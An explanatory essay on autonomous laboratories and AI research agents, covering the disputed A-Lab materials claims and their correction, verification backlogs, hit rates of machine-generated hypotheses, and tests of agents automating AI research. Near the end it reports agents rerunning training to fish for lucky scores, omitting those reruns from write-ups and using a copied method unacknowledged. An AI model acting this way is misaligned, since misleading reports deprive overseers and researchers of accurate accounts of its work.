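About a week after publication, VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, had posted his objections on X and written to Nature. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and five colleagues to examine the compounds one by one, and they published their analysis in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

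Leeman and colleagues examined 43 compounds: the 41 from the autonomous run and two that the Berkeley team made afterwards by regrinding or reheating samples. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the sample, which seems to break the lab's own rule for success. They counted errors in the other 36.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very badly | 18 |
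| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

Some compounds had more than one problem, and only one of the 36 had none.

Many of the bad fits missed strong peaks. A peak that the model doesn't account for usually means that the sample contains something unidentified, so the estimate that the target makes up more than half of the sample is unreliable too. For K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, those peaks matched ordinary chromium oxide.

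The most common problem was missing evidence of order. When a crystal contains two similar metals, they can occupy fixed positions in a repeating arrangement, which chemists call ordered, or share the same positions at random, which they call disordered. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because its calculations can't put a fraction of an atom in a position. If chemists have made only the disordered version of a material, the ordered version looks like a new compound that no one has made yet. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the 36 were probably known disordered materials.

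Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed human help, is a clear example. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel have fixed positions, which would produce a peak at about 21.1°. The measured pattern has no such peak. It does fit a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for decades. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and the width changes in proportion to the nickel content. In the Berkeley sample it was 4.203, so nickel's share of the metal atoms is

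(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26

or about one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. The sample therefore had the intended composition but not the predicted structure.

In other cases, the scan couldn't have shown whether the atoms were ordered. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost identically, and any order between them barely changes the pattern. Five of the targets were compounds of lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal order is at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

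For the eight changed structures, the ordered target fitted badly, so the Berkeley team tried a disordered version and still counted a good fit as a success. In most of these cases, the disordered version was already in the ICSD.

Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab probably made three compounds as predicted, which would be a success rate of 5% instead of 71%. Other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, too late to be included in the version of the ICSD used for the predictions. One of them is a natural mineral, and its description came out after the Berkeley team had submitted its paper. Predicting a compound that others then find is an achievement, but it isn't the discovery of a new material, and Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

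Their own fits are also limited, because they worked from digitised copies of the published plots, which are less precise than the original data, and they don't present the fits as definitive. The fits often show that a known material could explain the pattern as well as the target does. That is enough to reject a claim of discovery, but it doesn't prove that the target is absent.

### The reply and the correction

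Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted more data supporting the results and agreed that a person could do a better refinement. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do with its data.

For the correction, the team refined the original scans by hand and checked whether known materials could explain each pattern without the target. Reviewers then examined this new analysis. The team also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which it had included in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 successes, it confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. (These are a different 36 from the ones in the table of errors, which included the two compounds made with human help.)

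| | Original paper, 2023 | Corrected paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made by the A-Lab | 41 | 36 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Novelty | No known earlier synthesis for 52 targets | Targets new to the lab's software |

The two sides now disagree much less about novelty. According to the corrected paper, researchers had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

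The two teams still disagree about what counts as making a target. Szymanski and colleagues accept either an ordered or a partly disordered version, because the database can't represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order can change how a material conducts, responds to magnets or speeds up reactions. Both teams would probably describe the Mg₃NiO₄ sample similarly, but only Szymanski and colleagues call it a success. Their rule is reasonable for judging whether the lab can make a material of a given composition, but it is a poor test of the database's predictions, because a disordered material doesn't have the structure the database predicted.

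Some identifications also remain open to doubt. The team found no earlier report of CaNi(PO₃)₄, for example, so it could be new. But its predicted diffraction pattern is almost identical to that of a known nickel compound without calcium, so diffraction alone can't easily show that calcium entered the crystal. Leeman and colleagues also wanted measurements of the elements present, though such measurements give only an average when the sample is a mixture.

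On PubMed Central, a one-sentence summary below the corrected abstract still repeats the old claim that the A-Lab discovered 41 novel compounds.

### Seventeen days and 782 days

The correction came out on 19 January 2026, 782 days after the original paper went online. That is 46 times as long as the A-Lab took to make the compounds. The journal had accepted the paper after almost five months with the problems still in it.

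Very little of that time can have gone into checking. Neither side reports its hours, but if one expert needed a full working day for each compound, including a literature search, forty compounds would take eight weeks, or about 7% of the working days between publication and correction. The rest presumably went on arguing, writing, waiting for editors and reviewers, and doing other work. By Amdahl's law, software that did the checking instantly would have brought the correction forward by only eight weeks.

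How soon readers learned of the problems depended on where they looked. Anyone following Palgrave on X knew within days. Leeman and colleagues submitted their full analysis after 62 days, and it appeared in a journal five weeks later. The Nature paper itself showed the old numbers for more than two years. A chemist choosing what to make next could therefore have avoided the mistake early, but a program that collects results from published papers probably would not have.

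### When the lab outruns its checkers

The time needed to check results matters more when a laboratory runs continuously. If a lab produces 20 results a day, about the A-Lab's rate, and its experts can check only five, the backlog grows by 15 results a day.

| After | Produced | Checked | Waiting | Time needed to clear the queue if the lab stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 5 | 15 | 3 days |
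| 17 days | 340 | 85 | 255 | 51 days |
| 100 days | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 300 days |

If the experts check the results in order, each result waits three times as long as the lab had been running when it produced it. Doubling the lab's speed to 40 results a day leaves the number checked at five a day, and the queue grows by 35 a day instead of 15. Doubling the number of experts doubles the number of results checked. Leeman and colleagues similarly argue that robotic laboratories may be no faster than traditional ones if people still have to do the analysis.

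The lab could wait for each check before choosing its next experiment, but then it would run only five experiments a day. If it doesn't wait, it bases most of its choices on results that nobody has checked.

Checking only the claimed successes would shorten the queue. At the 37% success rate in the original paper, 20 experiments a day produce about seven claimed successes. The queue would grow by only two or three a day and would take about eight days to clear after a 17-day run. But nobody would notice when the software wrongly recorded a failure.

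Real laboratories don't always run at full speed. The A-Lab processed 2,455 samples over a year and a half, or about 4.5 a day, so experts who checked five a day would have kept up on average. They would have fallen behind during busy periods and caught up during quiet ones. A permanent backlog is more likely if a laboratory runs around the clock, as its builders want.

Results are also harder to check in some fields than in others. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach seems to suit molecular compounds better than inorganic solids. Changing the composition of a molecular compound changes its crystal structure in an obvious way. In an inorganic solid, one element can partly replace another while the structure stays the same, so the change is much easier to misread.

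### Mistakes that don't cancel out

A fast laboratory can average out random noise by collecting more data, but this doesn't correct errors that its software makes consistently. For example, if the software mistakes a known disordered material for a new ordered one, rescanning the same powder a hundred times will usually give the same wrong answer.

Stopping at the first success can make most of a lab's errors false successes, even if its software is equally likely to err in either direction. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target and needed only one success. Suppose the software misreads 5% of samples at random. For a target that no recipe can make, the chance of at least one false success in six tries is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If two of the six recipes do make the target, the software has to misread both to miss it, which is a 1 in 400 chance. With 29 targets of each kind, the lab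 would report about 37 successes, and about eight of them, more than a fifth, would be false.

The A-Lab's scoring method probably added its own bias. Its refinement program minimised R_wp, and a model with more adjustable numbers can usually reach a lower R_wp. A cubic crystal has one adjustable length, while the least symmetrical kind has three lengths and three angles. Ordered versions tend to be less symmetrical than disordered ones, so a score based only on fit favours the ordered version, which is also the one that looks new. When the fit was still poor, the team tried another version of the target. Leeman and colleagues argue that the team should have tested known materials at that point, as the re-analysis for the correction did.

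R_wp also doesn't distinguish serious mismatches from harmless ones. Slightly wrong peak shapes across the whole pattern can raise it as much as one missing peak, but the missing peak may mean the entire model is wrong. An expert would see the difference in the plot, so crystallographers advise against relying on R_wp alone.

Errors of this kind can spread. The A-Lab stored 88 reactions between pairs of ingredients and used them to predict the results of some experiments, which it then skipped. This can reduce the number of possible recipes by up to 80%. But one misidentified by-product could rule out a good recipe, and the lab would never run the experiment that would expose the mistake. If another group later trains its software on the results, the error spreads further.

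Mechanical failures, which affected about 3.9% of the A-Lab's tasks, stop the work, so they are much easier to notice than a misread pattern, which lets the work continue.

### Faster ways to check

A program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, but identifying a powder still takes judgement about which alternatives to rule out. Ceder's group has automated part of this work. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches for every plausible combination of crystals that could explain a pattern. It starts with the known crystals that contain the right elements and removes duplicates and unlikely candidates. It then builds explanations one crystal at a time. By default, it stops when the fit improves by less than 2% or the explanation already contains five crystals. It also gives preference to crystals whose dimensions need little adjustment, which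 makes it harder to force an unsuitable structure to fit.

Dara then reports all the explanations that fit well, not only the best. This addresses one of the main criticisms of the A-Lab, because a known mixture that fits well is now listed next to the hoped-for new compound. If they fit equally well, an expert has to choose between them or order another measurement. Dara can save people time looking for alternatives, but it can't distinguish two crystals that have the same pattern.

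Neural networks are faster still, but their accuracy on clean test data can be misleading. Fei and colleagues cite one network that identified single crystals with 98.5% accuracy in one test but only 80% on experimental scans. At that rate, a lab producing 20 results a day would get four wrong identifications a day on average.

Another approach is to save the slow measurements for doubtful cases. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose this for a laboratory that will print metal parts, and call it uncertainty-gated measurement. A model predicts the result of a slow test from a quick one and estimates its own uncertainty. The laboratory accepts the prediction if the uncertainty is low and runs the slow test if it is high.

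For example, pressing a hard point into a metal is quick and gives a fair idea of how much pulling force it can withstand, at least within one family of alloys. But a part with hidden pores can pass the hardness test and still break when pulled. Hur and Lee therefore want the model to use quick measurements only when they contain enough information, and to combine several when one isn't enough. They presented the idea at a workshop in July 2026, along with plans to measure its accuracy, cost and speed, but have not reported any results. Nobody knows yet how much time it would save.

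In the queue example, if the model's confidence is high for 15 of the 20 daily results, only five need a full check and the queue stops growing. But some of those 15 could still be wrong. The A-Lab's neural network already had a measure of confidence, the share of 100 slightly different versions of the network that gave the same answer. All 100 had learned from the same data, though, so they could all make the same mistake.

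Checking a few of the confident results at random would show how often they are wrong, though slowly. If 5% are wrong and the experts check one a day, they would need about two weeks for an even chance of finding the first error. By then, about ten wrong results would have entered the record. The random check would also use one of the experts' five daily checks, so the queue of doubtful results would start growing again by one a day.

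## How good are the hypotheses that machines propose?

Checking results takes less effort when more of the ideas being tested are right. Since the 2000s, machines have proposed hypotheses that hold up in the laboratory. In the small tests described below, between a third and nine tenths of the ideas tested worked. These rates are hard to interpret because people often chose which ideas to test, and the studies rarely show how often an ordinary guess would have worked.

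The kind of idea a machine proposes also matters. Some ideas, like Ada's film recipes, are points in a space that people have defined. Others explain why something happens. A machine might also propose a new space to search by suggesting an ingredient, variable or instrument that nobody had listed. Most of the evidence is about the first kind.

### Adam's 20 hypotheses

Adam, the yeast robot, proposed simple hypotheses, each naming the gene for an enzyme that catalyzes a known reaction. Its model of yeast metabolism was a logic program with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its researchers helped build this model and designed the basic format of the experiments.

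Sparkes and colleagues describe how Adam got from the model to a hypothesis. Adam listed the enzymes with no known gene, looked up the genes that make the same enzymes in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a statement such as `encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25')`, which means the gene YBR166C makes the enzyme with catalogue number 1.1.1.25. Logicians call this abduction, inferring a fact that would explain what is already known.

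Adam then used the model to make a prediction. If yeast lacks the gene for an enzyme, adding a chemical related to the missing reaction should affect its growth differently from that of normal yeast. Adam grew both kinds of yeast with and without the chemical, repeated each test many times and compared the growth curves.

Adam proposed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and tested all of them, without anyone first picking out the promising ones. The growth curves supported 18 at the usual 5% significance level. Five of these were already in the literature but missing from Adam's incomplete database, and one was probably a mistake. The other 12 were new.

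The known genes provide a rough check on the method. The literature contained strong evidence for six of Adam's hypotheses, and Adam's experiments supported five of them. King's group also tested some hypotheses more directly, by hand. They purified the proteins from three genes that Adam had linked to a single enzyme, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine, and all three proteins showed the expected activity. One of these genes was already in the literature, so the direct test confirmed two of the 12 new findings, while the evidence for the other ten came from growth curves.

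The probable mistake concerned the gene BCY1. Adam's growth tests suggested that it makes glutaminase, but the gene also helps regulate metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern. The gene may do both jobs. Adam's model couldn't represent this kind of regulation, so the software couldn't propose the alternative explanation. King now says that a scientist can discover only what "its language enables it to represent."

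### Eve and triclosan

Eve's best-known result came from a search for drugs that block the malaria parasite's version of DHFR, an enzyme the parasite needs to grow. Some older malaria drugs already work this way. People engineered yeast strains that depended on either the parasite's version of the enzyme or the human one, and gave each strain a different fluorescent colour. Eve grew three strains together in each well, added a drug, and checked whether it slowed the strains with the parasite enzyme but not the one with the human enzyme.

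Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018) report in *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action* that Eve screened about 1,600 approved drugs and picked out triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in some toothpastes. Eve tested every drug instead of using its algorithm to choose compounds, because Williams and colleagues considered the collection too small for the algorithm.

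People then checked the result in other ways. In a test tube, the enzyme from one malaria parasite was about 22 times as sensitive to triclosan as the human enzyme. Parasites that carried the human enzyme tolerated the drug better than ordinary parasites. Computer models of how triclosan fits the enzymes were also consistent with the result.

Scientists had known since 2001 that triclosan inhibits malaria parasites. They assumed that it blocked an enzyme for making fatty acids, but later work showed that the parasites don't need that enzyme while they live in blood cells. Eve found that triclosan also blocks another enzyme, DHFR, which could explain its effect there. TNP-470, an experimental cancer drug, was also known to affect malaria parasites, and Eve identified DHFR as a new target for it. In both cases, people had already chosen DHFR as the enzyme to block, and Eve found drugs that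 blocked it.

### Robin and Co-Scientist

Language models can draw on much more of the literature than Adam's logic program could, and their hypotheses can take different forms. On 19 May 2026, Nature published papers on Robin and Co-Scientist, two language-model systems whose hypotheses were followed up in the laboratory. According to Nature Asia, both teams say that a scientist would always be involved.

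Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposes treatments and experiments and analyses the results. Its team applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) recounts that Robin suggested ripasudil, a drug used mainly for glaucoma. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues describe follow-up tests in human retinal cells in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2026). They also discuss a second compound, KL001, and say that, as far as they know, nobody had proposed its mechanism for this disease.

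Ripasudil blocks an enzyme called ROCK. The team behind Robin told The Scientist (*An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*) that, to its knowledge, no other group had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration. Some people online replied that the idea was obvious in retrospect. Both claims may be right, since ripasudil already treats another eye disease and trying it on this one is a short step, even if nobody had taken it. The team agrees that this wasn't a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo. Ripasudil still needs preclinical tests and clinical trials for this disease, and one or two promising compounds are too few to show how often Robin's suggestions work.

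Google's Co-Scientist uses agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model to propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in pairs. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which rises when it wins a comparison. The agents then refine the top-rated hypotheses and compare them again. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests of the system's hypotheses about acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and liver fibrosis.

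| Task | Who chose what to test | Tested | Worked in cells | Was it already known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs for leukaemia | Oncologists chose from the 30 top-ranked drugs | 5 | 3 | Earlier evidence existed |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | Experts chose from a ranked list | 3 | 1 | The drug was new to leukaemia, but its target wasn't |
| Targets for liver fibrosis | Experts chose three top-ranked targets | 3 | 2 | One of the working drugs was already a cancer treatment |

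Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first row, had already been tested in a Phase 2 trial in leukaemia patients, with limited benefit. Those patients had already had many earlier treatments, and Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug to new patients instead.

The success in the second row was KIRA6. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of non-cancerous cells took 180 nanomolar. But two of the four leukaemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, making the drug roughly 5 to 10 times less potent against them than against the non-cancerous cells. Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. The drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects in one type of leukaemia cell, but the results in another were mixed.

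In a fourth task, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread among many species of bacteria. A research team had found the answer but hadn't yet published it, and gave Co-Scientist the question with a little background. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's main finding, that these pieces of DNA interact with the tails of different viruses and so reach more kinds of bacteria. This is the most impressive of the four results because the finding was unpublished. But it is a single case, and people had already done part of the work of discovery by choosing a question they knew had an interesting answer.

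### Three out of five, compared with what?

Co-Scientist's three successes in five tests may be excellent or ordinary, depending on how often a randomly chosen approved drug would pass the same test. Many drugs slow the growth of cells in a dish if the dose is high enough. If 5% of approved drugs would pass, Co-Scientist's 60% success rate would be 12 times the base rate, and five random picks would do at least as well only about once in 860 tries. If 40% would pass, 60% would be only 1.5 times the base rate, and random picks would do at least as well almost a third of the time. The main text of the paper doesn't compare Co-Scientist's picks with randomly chosen drugs, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

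For the drugs with no earlier evidence, the result is weak even if the base rate is low. With a base rate of 5%, three drugs picked at random would include at least one success about one time in seven.

It is also unclear how much of the success was due to the oncologists. They chose five of the 30 drugs, and nobody tested the other 25. Co-Scientist's own hit rate could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if none of those would have worked, to 93%, if all of them would have. Testing a few of the rejected drugs would have narrowed this range. It would also help to know how well the oncologists would have done with a list of their own.

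Adam's base rate is easier to estimate. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so if three of them make the lysine enzyme, a random guess has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. All three genes that Adam proposed passed the direct test, which is far better than chance. But a biologist could have run the same search for similar sequences with standard software and might have produced much the same list. Adam's contribution was to do this systematically for 13 enzymes and then carry out the experiments.

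The base rate also affects how much to trust a hit. Williams and colleagues point out that when very few compounds work, it is hard to design a test that avoids an appreciable number of false hits. Suppose eight of 1,600 drugs work, and a test detects 90% of those but also passes 2% of the others. Screening all 1,600 would give about seven true hits and 32 false ones, so fewer than one hit in five would be real. Now suppose a machine proposes only ten of the drugs, and five of them work. The same test would give 4.5 true hits and 0.1 false ones on average, but nobody would test the other three drugs that work.

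### Can a language model pick out its best ideas?

When a system produces more ideas than people can test, it needs to rank them well. Co-Scientist's average Elo ratings across 203 research goals kept rising the longer it ran. But those ratings come from the system's own comparisons, so they may reflect which ideas the model tends to pick rather than which are true.

In a small test, human experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals without knowing which system had produced it. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 for 11 goals, so the lead could easily be luck. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

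In the first three rounds of OpenAI and Ginkgo's study of cell-free protein synthesis, Smith and colleagues had another language model act as a principal investigator and score GPT-5's designs. In laboratory tests, the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. Costs kept falling in the next two rounds, when the team chose among the valid designs at random.

The team calls this inconclusive, which seems right, because other things changed at the same time. Each design was a whole plate of mixtures, so a mediocre design could still contain one excellent mixture. The team also used the scores to decide which designs to run, so the designs it tested may have differed too little in score for a pattern to show. A better test would be to run a random sample of designs and compare their scores with the results. Until someone does this, there is little reason to think that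 a language model's score can replace an experiment.

### Fenced-in explorers

Coley calls today's best autonomous laboratories "fenced-in explorers". They search quickly within a well-defined space, but are limited to hypotheses that they are equipped to test. Some sceptics go further and say that these laboratories only fill in gaps between things people already know.

The score that an autonomous laboratory is set up to maximise limits what it can discover. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin after mould killed the bacteria on one of his plates. A laboratory set up to maximise bacterial growth would record that plate as a failure and avoid similar conditions. Its software could flag results that differ sharply from its predictions, but most of them would probably come from spills and broken incubators, and somebody would have to sort through them. A laboratory is also limited to the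 properties that its instruments can measure.

A laboratory limited to hypotheses of a fixed form can still find something new. Pairing each of 6,000 genes with each of 13 enzymes gives 78,000 possible hypotheses of the kind Adam tested, and its experiments supported 12 new ones for which nobody had evidence. The restriction is a stronger objection to the idea that such laboratories will produce new concepts. People chose the form of Adam's hypotheses, and Adam couldn't change it even when, as with BCY1, the right explanation may have needed a different form.

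Language models can at least suggest going beyond the options they are given. In the Ginkgo study, GPT-5 requested extra ingredients, and several of them ended up in the best mixtures. The machines could already handle liquids of that kind, however, so this was a much smaller request than asking for a new type of measurement.

King is more optimistic than Coley about where the field is heading. He judges progress by the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and writes that "Progress is ahead of schedule." But he mostly agrees with Coley about current systems. He says they usually work in domains that people have chosen, with largely predetermined instruments and forms of hypothesis, and rarely invent experimental techniques or decide for themselves which problems are important. Coley thinks these limits can be expanded, and calls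 expanding them the field's perennial challenge. The two differ mainly in how soon they expect that to happen.

"Ahead of schedule" is hard to interpret when the goal is 24 years away. Still, the move from Adam's single form of hypothesis to Co-Scientist's open-ended ones is real progress. Co-Scientist's published hit rates probably understate what a similar system could do now. It ran on Gemini 2.0, which was already several generations old when the paper appeared, and Gottweis and colleagues expect newer models to produce substantially better hypotheses.

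### What better ideas do for speed

Better hypotheses reduce the number of experiments needed for a discovery, but they don't shorten each experiment. If a fraction p of hypotheses are right, a laboratory that tests them one at a time needs 1/p tests on average to find a correct one. If it tests k at once, it needs an average of 1/[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] rounds. The table applies this to Adam's four-day experiments, assuming the tests are error-free.

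| Average time to find a correct hypothesis | 1 in 20 is right | 1 in 4 is right | All are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one at a time | 80 days | 16 days | 4 days |
| Testing 20 at a time | 6.2 days | 4.0 days | 4 days |

Raising the share of correct hypotheses from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4 makes finding a correct one five times faster if the laboratory tests them one at a time. If it tests 20 at once, the search is only about 1.5 times faster, because a batch of 20 usually contains a correct hypothesis even at the lower rate. Better hypotheses therefore save the most time when experiments are too expensive to run in parallel, as clinical trials are, and mainly save materials when experiments are cheap.

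Williams and colleagues used Eve's data to measure how many experiments an algorithm could save. They replayed a screen of 14,400 compounds and let the algorithm choose which to test next. In one replay, the most economical point to stop was after testing a third to a half of the collection. Stopping there reduces the number of tests by a factor of two to three but misses some hits, and each test still takes as long as before.

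The search takes at least the four days in the last column, however good the hypotheses are. Co-Scientist's two days on the bacterial hypothesis did not include testing it, and the evidence that it was correct came from the research team's own experiments.

Better hypotheses can still shorten the work that follows an experiment. In the example with 1,600 drugs, screening all of them left 32 false hits to retest, while testing the machine's ten suggestions left almost none. If a laboratory's experts can check five results a day, checking would take more than a week after the full screen but only one day after testing the machine's suggestions.

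## Which limits remain when the experiments run on computers?

In AI research, the usual experiment is a training run. A program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model does better at some task, and researchers then test the model. This avoids physical delays such as waiting for yeast to grow or clearing a clogged powder dispenser. But a run still takes time, and its result depends partly on chance. Someone also has to choose which runs are worth doing and check whether their results are true.

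| In an autonomous laboratory | In AI research | Does the limit remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, reagents and restocking | Rented chips | Mostly gone |
| Building and adapting the set-up | Installing and debugging software | Mostly gone, since agents can do it |
| Cycle time | Length of a training run | Yes, but more chips can shorten it |
| Throughput | Compute | Yes |
| Noisy measurements | Chance variation between runs | Yes |
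| Stand-in measurements | Small models and test scores | Yes |
| Verification | Repeating runs, reading code, checking claims | Yes, unless a program can check the whole result |
| Choice of problem | Choice of problem | Yes |

Researchers measure compute, the processing available for training and testing models, in GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of chip that trains most AI models. OpenRSI, which is building a set of tests for AI research agents, lists one task at 18,432 GPU-hours per run. If one experiment uses that much compute, it takes 12 days on 64 GPUs, or 18 hours on 1,024 GPUs provided the work divides perfectly.

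This gives AI researchers an option that biologists don't have. With 1,024 GPUs, they can run 16 such experiments side by side in 12 days, or run them one after another in the same 12 days, using all the GPUs for each. Running them in sequence gives researchers 15 chances to use earlier results, in principle without reducing throughput. In practice, the chips lose some time exchanging data, so very short cycles reduce throughput somewhat.

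Noise remains because training usually starts from random numbers and presents the examples in random order, so two runs of the same recipe get different scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point and a new method adds half a point, researchers would have to run each method 32 times for the difference to be twice its standard error. They can make a run repeatable by fixing the random choices, but then a score that was high by chance will be just as high on every repeat.

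The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much this can matter. One version counts the steps needed to train a small language model to a set standard. The contest accepted a baseline recipe at 3,250 steps, but the same recipe needed 3,290 under the stricter check used by the AI company Prime Intellect. An agent running GPT-5.5, 18th in the company's ranking, then cut this to 3,234. Its gain of 56 steps is only slightly larger than the 40-step difference between the two checks. The latest claimed record is 2,600 steps, an improvement far too large to be explained by the difference between checks.

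The small model is also a stand-in for larger ones, much as Ada's pseudomobility is a stand-in. A trick that saves steps when training a model with 124 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) may not help a model thousands of times larger, and the only sure way to find out is to train the larger model, which is expensive.

### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could carry out the whole research process, from having an idea to showing that it works (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked them to invent a method of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from large amounts of data. The standard to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude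 Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and had to improve on a strong existing method.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

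Both write-ups made the results sound better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a good score. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average, even if the method is useless. The agents' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns. Both agents also described their inventions in detail, although these did little and drew on existing work that the agents barely acknowledged.

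A person therefore had to check everything, as with the A-Lab's powders. The A-Lab's software misread its data, whereas these agents interpreted their data correctly but reported it misleadingly. That problem may be harder to fix, because better measurement software wouldn't have helped.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, which it didn't mention, although it had searched for the term "SDPO" in the code it was given. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. These scores reflect an unknown mixture of memory, programming skill and invention.

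They do help to interpret the 15%. Neither of these models matched the original result, and nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Having the idea wasn't enough, so part of the gap must come from carrying it out. The standard was also high, because Epoch AI compared the agents with a human method that had already succeeded. A typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might well invent nothing as good.

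### Two unpublished questions

A program could compute the score in Epoch AI's test, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose questions that have no such score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' work. One question was about how to control the persona a language model adopts. The other was about how to detect changes in the character of the data reaching a certain kind of model.

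The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate credits for GPUs. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, the agent found and fixed the fault. At the A-Lab, a graduate student has to be woken when a rack jams, but a program can often repair another program. People stepped in only to patch a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

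The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' starting ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets, dropped them when the results were poor, and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never tried a new one, though it had more than 100 hours left.

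Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so compute did not limit them. They also received plenty of criticism from an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The reviewer may be less useful than it looks, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

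Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of slightly older models, found similar impatience and overconfidence. Its agent beat the supplied baselines in only 1 of 15 evaluations, although one run surpassed the published solution to a task from a leading conference.

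Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But bias is unlikely to explain scores this low. The engineering went better than the team expected. Of the 11 collaborators who made predictions, nine thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The result also matches *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), in which AI researchers said that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

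The study did not include Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's test.

Newer models still seem to have this weakness. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One of its tasks was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving fast on tasks that a program can score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected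 of an employee.

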